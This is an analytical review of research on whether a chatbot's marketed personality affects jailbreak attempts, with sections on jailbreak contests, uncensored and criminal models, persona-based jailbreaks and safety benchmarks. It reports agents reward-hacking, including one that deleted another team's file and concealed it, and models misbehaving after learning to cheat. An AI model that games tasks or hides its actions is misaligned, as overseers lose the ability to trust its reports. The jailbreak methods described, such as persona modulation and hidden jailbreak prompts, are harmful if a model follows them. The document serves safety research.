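An operator who hides something can attract attacks for reasons unrelated to a company's image. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses people who trick social media accounts into revealing that a language model is writing the posts, and presents this as a way to resist such bots. It reproduces a widely shared but unverified screenshot in which an account spreading falsehoods about the war in Ukraine seems to reveal that it is a bot. People who trick accounts in this way want to expose whoever runs them,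 and may not care how the operator presents them.

### Goody-2, a chatbot that refuses everything

BRAIN's *GOODY-2 is the world's most responsible AI model* advertises a chatbot that parodies careful ones. BRAIN boasts that the chatbot treats every question, even "2+2", as offensive and dangerous, and that it scores 0% on standard tests of ability.

People tried to break Goody-2 anyway. In *What foods are high in vitamin C?*, an anonymous forum thread about it, one user tried to override its instructions and then asked for the square root of four. Goody-2 refused and claimed to have reported the user to the authorities. In another exchange, someone pretended that their baby was choking and got a lecture about relying on AI in an emergency.

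These users didn't need the answers. They already knew the square root of four, and the joke was to get it from a bot that would not give it. The refusals were the whole attraction, so Goody-2 isolates part of the challenge explanation unusually well. But a few posts in a thread cannot show how common such attempts were. BRAIN also built the bot as a joke for visitors to play with, and someone who spends five minutes teasing a parody might not bother to attack a careful assistant that answers most questions.

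### Contests that invite attacks

Anthropic has asked people to attack its safeguards. In a first round, it offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that makes a model answer a whole set of forbidden questions. According to a passage Willison quotes, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. None of them got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak. This criterion disappointed Willison, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a serious gap.

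The prototype they attacked also refused too many harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic then built a version that, according to The Decoder, blocked only an additional 0.38% of harmless requests but needed 23.7% more computing power. In Anthropic's automated tests, this version cut the success rate of artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

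Anthropic opened a demonstration of the new version to outsiders from 3 to 10 February 2025. It was meant to test protection against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The 339 active participants had more than 300,000 interactions with the system. The system withstood attacks for five days, but four people eventually passed all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

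The participants averaged almost 900 interactions each, about four times as many messages as each of Zo's organised attackers sent. A public challenge can produce a very high attempt rate, but Anthropic had invited these people, given them levels to pass and, in the first round, offered them money. A company that merely advertises a careful assistant does none of this, so the contests can't show how many attacks a careful image attracts by itself. They are also weak evidence about the failure mix, because Anthropic chose the forbidden questions.

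### Whether attackers care about a chatbot's image

Some skilled attackers object to a company's claims about safety. One man whom Inie and colleagues interviewed did not want OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or anyone else to believe the company had its models under control. He wanted people to understand that against a clever opponent, "these things will break down immediately". This is a clear example of the challenge explanation, because he wanted to undermine confidence in the safeguards.

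Most of the interviewees had other reasons, chiefly curiosity and fun. One had drawn about 100,000 viewers with a single post, and another hoped to be hired to attack models. Alex Albert, who ran a website for sharing jailbreaks, told Fortune (2023) that a successful prompt felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. People who want this kind of challenge need a chatbot with limits, but almost any major chatbot has them.

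Inie and colleagues did their interviews before xAI launched Grok, so the participants could not choose a comparably prominent rival with an edgy image. They also recruited people who already posted about attacking models, which probably favoured those who enjoyed an audience.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a more recent interview study, also points to motives other than a chatbot's image. Researchers who study attacks on models said they were drawn to the work by filling technical gaps, responding to their organisations, making models safer and seeing ordinary people attack chatbots. But as professionals, they would have reasons to test a system whatever they thought of its advertising.

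Security companies have attacked both kinds of chatbot. According to a SecurityWeek report quoted in Slashdot's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' For Enterprise*, the same researchers broke Grok 4 in two days and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 24 hours. Only xAI, which makes Grok, had marketed its chatbot as rebellious. Together with the exposés that followed every major release in 2022 and 2023, this suggests that skilled attackers choose targets mostly for their novelty and importance.

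A careful image may have more effect on what these attackers ask for. Inie and colleagues' participants described games in which they tried to get a drug recipe, ideas for crimes or ways to evade tax. A few doubted that offensive language was an important kind of harm. Such attackers would make dangerous instructions a larger share of the chatbot's failures, as the challenge explanation predicts. But such instructions are harder to get from most chatbots than a rude joke, so people who enjoy difficulty might ask for them however the chatbot is advertised.

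Ordinary users affect the attempt rate more because there are so many of them. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024, 93% of whom used ChatGPT. About a quarter (231 people) had tried at least once to get something that a chatbot had refused. They were about equally likely to cite entertainment, exploring the bot's limits and wanting specific information as reasons.

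By our calculation, these 231 people were about two-thirds of those who had ever noticed a refusal. This fits the release explanation's claim that refusals lead to further attempts. But the survey asked only about attempts that followed a refusal, so it could not identify people who provoked a bot without being refused. Many of the attempts were also not provocations in our sense. One person was writing a book and wanted a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often be a better description than jailbreaking.

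Most of these attempts are probably unsophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Chatbots' replies became less toxic over the period studied, which suggests that safeguards improved while users' methods stayed about the same.

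Advertising could still affect how people react to a refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes an experiment in which people's opinions of a chatbot's reply depended mostly on whether the reply matched their expectations, and hardly at all on why they had asked. If this holds outside the experiment, a refusal would annoy users more when it came from a bot sold as unfiltered. Some of Grok's paying customers complained about refusals for this reason. The experiment measured only opinions, so it does not show that annoyed users would attack the bot.

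### Who uses models sold as uncensored

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run or alter it without the original developer's involvement. Many people have altered such models so that they rarely refuse requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 of these on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. 10a Labs also summarises *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which identified about 11,000 using a different method.

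Makers of chatbots with few limits often advertise them by putting a word such as "uncensored" in the model's name or description. Venice.ai, a commercial service, commissioned a model that it called the most uncensored yet, and reported that the model refused only 2.2% of requests. The company sells separate products for uncensored role-play and sexual images, alongside ordinary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

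To learn how people use uncensored models, 10a Labs examined 1,643 GitHub applications that use or recommend them. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. Only 92 applications were for sexual role-play or stories, and these attracted little attention on GitHub. Many people may still want sexual content, since one popular service can have more users than hundreds of small projects.

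The researchers classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. They considered the rest ambiguous. For example, a security tester and a criminal hacker might both want the same program. The researchers used an AI model to sort the applications and did not check its accuracy against human judgement, so the 25% is a rough estimate.

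Developers who want a model without limits may use the label "uncensored" to decide which ones to consider, but convenience also seems to strongly affect which ones they adopt. One family of models, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications, mainly because developers can install it with a single command. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up when installation became easier, months before the supply of uncensored models surged.

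### Chatbots advertised to criminals

Criminal chatbots have openly malicious names, such as WormGPT, Evil-GPT and BadGPT. *Malla* (2024) studied 25 listings for such services on nine underground markets and forums between April and October 2023. Sellers advertised help with writing malicious code, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and scam websites. WormGPT cost €109 a month and BadGPT $120 a month, while Evil-GPT cost $10.

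When a chatbot is sold to criminals, an edgy name describes the product. A buyer who pays for WormGPT to write a phishing email expects it to comply and isn't trying to provoke it or embarrass the seller. The advertising probably does affect who seeks out these services, since the listings appear where criminals shop and advertise what criminals need. But the published counts cover only listings, not how many people bought access or whether the services worked as advertised.

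Some chatbots sold as uncensored ran on models that still had limits. The researchers found that BadGPT was one of these, and they recovered jailbreak prompts from the code of three services. In such cases, the seller does the jailbreaking once and hides it inside the product, so customers can type plain requests. A researcher who saw only the customers' messages would count no jailbreaks.

### Why fewer jailbreaks need not mean less harm

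An experiment by Shen and colleagues shows how misleading a count of jailbreaks can be. They asked six models questions that OpenAI's rules did not allow. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them without a jailbreak and an average of 69% with the jailbreaks tested. Dolly, an open model with little safety training, answered 86% without a jailbreak, so its users got more forbidden answers without trying to bypass its safeguards.

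The questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaigning, which are often harmless. The researchers did not measure whether the answers would have helped anyone commit a crime, and small open models may give worse help than large commercial ones. Even models sold as uncensored don't always comply with unsafe requests. They complied with 74.1% of them in research by Sokhansanj that 10a Labs cites.

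Removing a chatbot's limits lowers the attempt rate partly by definition, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of hostile requests. That number may even rise if Zeng and colleagues are right that "uncensored" models attract users who are hostile from the start.

The reasons people make these requests probably change as well. A slur from a model that will say anything gives users little to brag about, so showing off should account for less of the output, and sexual content, fraud and malware for more. The applications and criminal listings fit this, but they count the products developers offer rather than the requests users make. Nobody has published a representative sample of what people ask these models in private.

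Harmful uses of downloaded models are also harder to stop, because no company can update a copy on someone else's computer the way OpenAI could update ChatGPT for everyone when DAN spread. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each uncensored model an average of 2.4 times. Hugging Face no longer hosts the account that had published 936 of the copies, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies of that account's models are still circulating.

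Several of DAN's makers expected open models to soon make the debate about ChatGPT's limits obsolete. Uncensored models became easy to get, but people kept attacking the restricted ones. Some may have wanted the restricted models because they were better or more convenient, while people who attack chatbots for fun still needed limits to break.

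## The same tests given to differently advertised models

When testers send the same prompts to several chatbots, the results can differ only in how often each chatbot complies. Grok came last in one of these comparisons, which covered antisemitism and extremism. In tests of dangerous instructions and of cheating, some of Google's Gemini models did about as badly as Grok or worse, although Google does not market Gemini as rebellious.

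### Antisemitism and extremism

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six models between August and October 2025, soon after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) draws on more than 25,000 chats about prejudice against Jews, hostility to Zionism and extremist conspiracy theories. The researchers used survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, document summaries and images. Human and AI evaluators assessed how well each model detected and countered hateful ideas.

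JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* reports that Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. Grok's last place fits its edgy image, but Meta's Llama has no such image and scored only ten points higher. If the scores were unrelated to advertising, the only edgy bot among the six would still have a one in six chance of coming last.

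The ADL modelled its tests on average users, "not bad actors", and many of the prompts were therefore not provocations. Models did worst when summarising documents. Some gave arguments for hateful theories, such as the claim that Jews control the financial system, without saying the theories were harmful. A model that accurately summarises a hateful document has done what the user asked, and people disagree about whether it should also rebut it. A chatbot that avoids lecturing its users could therefore lose many points without writing a slur. Other failures were less debatable, such as a YouTube script that blamed "Jewish-controlled central banks" for every major economic collapse.

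### Safety for children

*AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, gave Grok its worst verdict, "Unacceptable". The testers used accounts for teenagers aged 13 to 17 and avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers would not know. They found erotic role-play, sexually violent language and conspiracy theories, some of it with "Kids Mode" on. Robbie Torney, who leads the nonprofit's AI assessments, called Grok "among the worst we've seen" in its announcement of the results.

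Six months later, Common Sense Media (2026) also found "unacceptable risks" to children in the AI answers built into Google Search. The testers' complaints were different, though. Google's AI missed signs that children were in crisis, gave inappropriate advice and made factual errors. The organisation had earlier rated Gemini's versions for children and teenagers "high risk", as *Google Gemini dubbed ‘high risk’ for kids and teens* reported.

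When teenagers showed signs of mental illness, Grok failed in the same way as Google's search answers, so that failure has no obvious connection with Grok's edgy image. The sexual role-play is more clearly connected with that image, because xAI built companion characters for it. A product's advertised character may therefore be a better guide to the kinds of failure to expect than to its overall rating. However, the testers reviewed each product separately and did not give them all the same set of prompts.

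### Dangerous instructions

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, under identical conditions, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. Grok has an edgy image, but Gemini's is conventional, as are those of the two models that withstood the attempts.

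EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* ranks models on an index based partly on the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Grok 4.20 scored 71 out of 100, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat and two points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another version, Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, came last with 60, 11 points below the ordinary version.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with a chemical or biological weapon. For biological weapons, it gives 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Such gaps matter less when a determined attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 72% chance against the second. Real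 attempts are not independent, since some attackers are better than others and people learn from their failures.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which is which. In a spring 2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymous models and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). In a November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which Nvidia does not advertise as edgy.

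Because the models were anonymous, their reputations could hardly influence which ones people attacked or how hard they tried, unless participants recognized a model by its style. The contests therefore measure success rates against real people, who adapt in ways a fixed list of prompts cannot. Gray Swan could also use the contests to study what people try to make the models do. If it showed the models' names to a random half of the participants, any difference in what the two halves tried would be an effect of reputation.

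Developers publish their own safety results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. These results are a poor basis for comparing companies because each developer chooses its own prompts and decides what counts as a failure.

### Cheating on tasks

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, also measures *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the scoring system without doing the job properly. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might tamper with the program that grades it or cross a boundary it was supposed to respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

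Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The table combines results from the tracker and from Faisal's report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
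| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between Grok and the best models is far too large to be due to chance. The order of models with similar scores is less certain, because the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5).

Google sells Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon under the same name and with much the same image, but Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon. The cheating rates of Anthropic's two Opus models differ more than threefold. The companies' advertising did not cause these differences, so Grok's image need not be the reason for its high score.

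The agents cheated even though nobody in these scenarios was trying to make them misbehave, and the cheating has little direct connection with offensive speech. The two could be connected indirectly if a model that learns to break rules in one setting goes on to break them in others. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A ranking of finished products cannot show whether training a model to be irreverent makes it cheat more.

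A low score also doesn't guarantee honesty. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. The rankings also vary by hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection hidden in the material an agent reads, while attackers succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases when allowed 15 attempts. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

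### Testing a model without its public character

Many comparisons test models without their advertised personalities. Testers usually reach a model through its *API*, a connection that lets other software send it prompts directly, and the instructions that make the chatbot witty or rude in the company's app may be missing there. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index built by testing commercial models through their developers' own APIs. The testers ran open-weight models on their own computers without any separate safety filters, to imitate what a motivated attacker could do.

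Giving models the same tests is a fair way to compare them, but a single score for Grok reveals little about how it behaves on X. Common Sense Media tested Grok's app, its website and its account on X, and found that the account had weaker content rules than the app and was even more permissive of stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories.

Artificial Analysis also chose harms that almost everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks and the sexual abuse of children. It left out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and listed nonconsensual sexual images for later. These choices make the results easier to defend, but they exclude much of what an edgy character is likely to affect, including the two kinds of output that caused Grok's largest scandals.

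A test that used only harmful requests would favour careful bots, and a model that refused everything, such as the parody Goody-2, would get a perfect score. For its index, Artificial Analysis therefore also sends harmless requests on the same subjects and combines the two results, giving more weight to refusing the harmful ones. A company that advertises its chatbot as frank can reasonably object to any test that counts refusals without this correction.

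### How an assigned character changes what a model writes

To find out whether an irreverent character itself weakens a model's refusals, researchers have to change the character and keep the model the same. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and instructing it to speak as a bitter comedian makes the words such a person would use more likely. But developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly while speaking as a polite assistant. The more a role differs from that assistant, the less certain it is that the refusals will carry over.

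Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind for *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023). They used the system prompt to give ChatGPT different personas, including the boxer Muhammad Ali, and collected more than half a million replies. Depending on the persona, the replies were up to six times as toxic as usual. Some targets, such as particular races, drew about three times as much toxicity as others regardless of the persona, so the model's own biases also affected whom it insulted.

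A persona can also make a model give dangerous help. Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues used an AI system to design characters willing to comply with particular harmful requests (*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, 2023). GPT-4 gave harmful answers 0.23% of the time without the personas and 42.5% with them.

Both experiments used models from 2023, which companies have long since replaced. Shah and colleagues, like DAN's makers, chose their characters to defeat the safeguards. A company that writes a sarcastic character for its own product can train the model to keep refusing harmful requests in that role. The experiments show that a character can weaken a model's limits, but they don't show that a sarcastic character necessarily does.

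Newer research examines *activations*, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text, and finds patterns in them that correspond to traits. For *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues gave small open models opposite instructions, for example to be evil and not to be evil. They subtracted the average activations under one instruction from those under the other to get a direction that represented the trait. Adding this direction to the activations during a conversation made the model show more of the trait, even without the instruction.

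*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) linked such patterns to much broader misbehaviour. Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers traced this largely to one internal feature, which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misbehaving model behave better. Some of the other features they found were related to sarcasm and satire.

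That last finding gives some reason to worry about edgy characters, since training a model to be sarcastic might strengthen features that also produce bad advice. But satire often consists of deliberately terrible advice, which is different from teasing a user while giving a good answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether training a model only to tease people makes it more willing to help with a crime.

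In the closest experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on factual and medical questions and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. They still refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before. Versions retrained to sound cold did not become similarly unreliable.

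Tone and limits were therefore partly separate in these models. Changing the tone left refusals roughly intact, but the friendly character caused other failures, which a company that checked only refusals would have missed. The results for the cold versions are somewhat reassuring about blunt chatbots, but being cold is different from being rebellious, and nobody had told those models to enjoy offending people.

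### ChatGPT's selectable personalities

OpenAI has offered a sarcastic chatbot without advertising it as unrestricted. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let ChatGPT users choose among four new personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. That November it renamed them and added others, describing the cynical one as critical and sarcastic. Users who chose that personality could get mocking answers from the same model that served everyone else.

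OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, lets users change a model's default tone. But neither users nor companies that build on the model can remove some prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. A cynical ChatGPT should therefore refuse the same requests as a friendly one, though in a ruder tone.

There is little public evidence on whether it does. OpenAI reported that the first four personalities met or exceeded its internal standard for avoiding *sycophancy*, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. That result is encouraging given what happened to the warm models, but it doesn't show how often the personalities refuse harmful requests. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many of the same harmful requests each personality answers.

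Such a test could be small. If the default personality complied with 2% of harmful requests and the cynical one with 4%, about 1,100 requests to each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Testers would need to include requests for insults and cruel jokes as well as requests about weapons, because a sarcastic character is most likely to break its rules when its normal style is close to a forbidden one. They should also hold long conversations, since a model can drift from its instructions over many exchanges.

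In Grok, xAI gave teenagers a companion called Good Rudi, a red panda, and offered adults a foul-natured counterpart called Bad Rudi. Common Sense Media found that in long conversations Good Rudi began replying in the voices of the adult companions and engaged in sexual role-play. Setting a teenager's account to the mild character was not enough to keep the limits in place, though the fault may have been in the app's software rather than the model.

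If a sarcastic personality keeps its limits, a company can offer one without hostile users succeeding as often as they have with Grok. OpenAI could also study what users attempt by comparing what the same people asked ChatGPT before and after they switched to its cynical personality. However, people who already wanted to provoke the bot might choose that personality for that purpose. Assigning the personality at random for a week would solve this problem, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the personality's description from the effect of the bot's behaviour.

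### What users choose to try

Fixed prompts cannot show what people will ask, and a test's overall score depends on the mix of prompts its designers chose. Suppose a chatbot complies with 20% of requests for cruel jokes and 2% of requests for dangerous instructions. A tester who sends equal numbers of each will find that it complies with 11% overall. If the chatbot's slogan leads users to ask for 19 cruel jokes for every dangerous instruction, it will comply with about 19% of those requests in real use. Another chatbot could have the same 11% score and be much safer in practice because its users mostly ask for things it refuses.

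Test designers also have to think of each request in advance. A tester in 2025 would have had little reason to include a "vulgar" post about a football disaster, or to ask for a stranger in a bikini in the words that later spread on X. Gray Swan's contests partly solve this by letting participants invent their attacks, but the organisers still choose the goals and pay for successful attacks. People who attack a chatbot to amuse their friends may want something that no benchmark covers.

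Companies could compare their bots' safeguards and their users' requests by exchanging samples. They would take random samples of user requests to an edgy bot and a careful one, remove personal details, and give both samples to both bots. If the edgy bot failed more often on both samples, its safeguards would be weaker. If both bots failed more often on the requests from the edgy bot's users, those users would be asking for riskier things. The test would not show whether the edgy image had attracted such users or changed how they behaved, and it would miss how conversations develop in response to a bot's replies.
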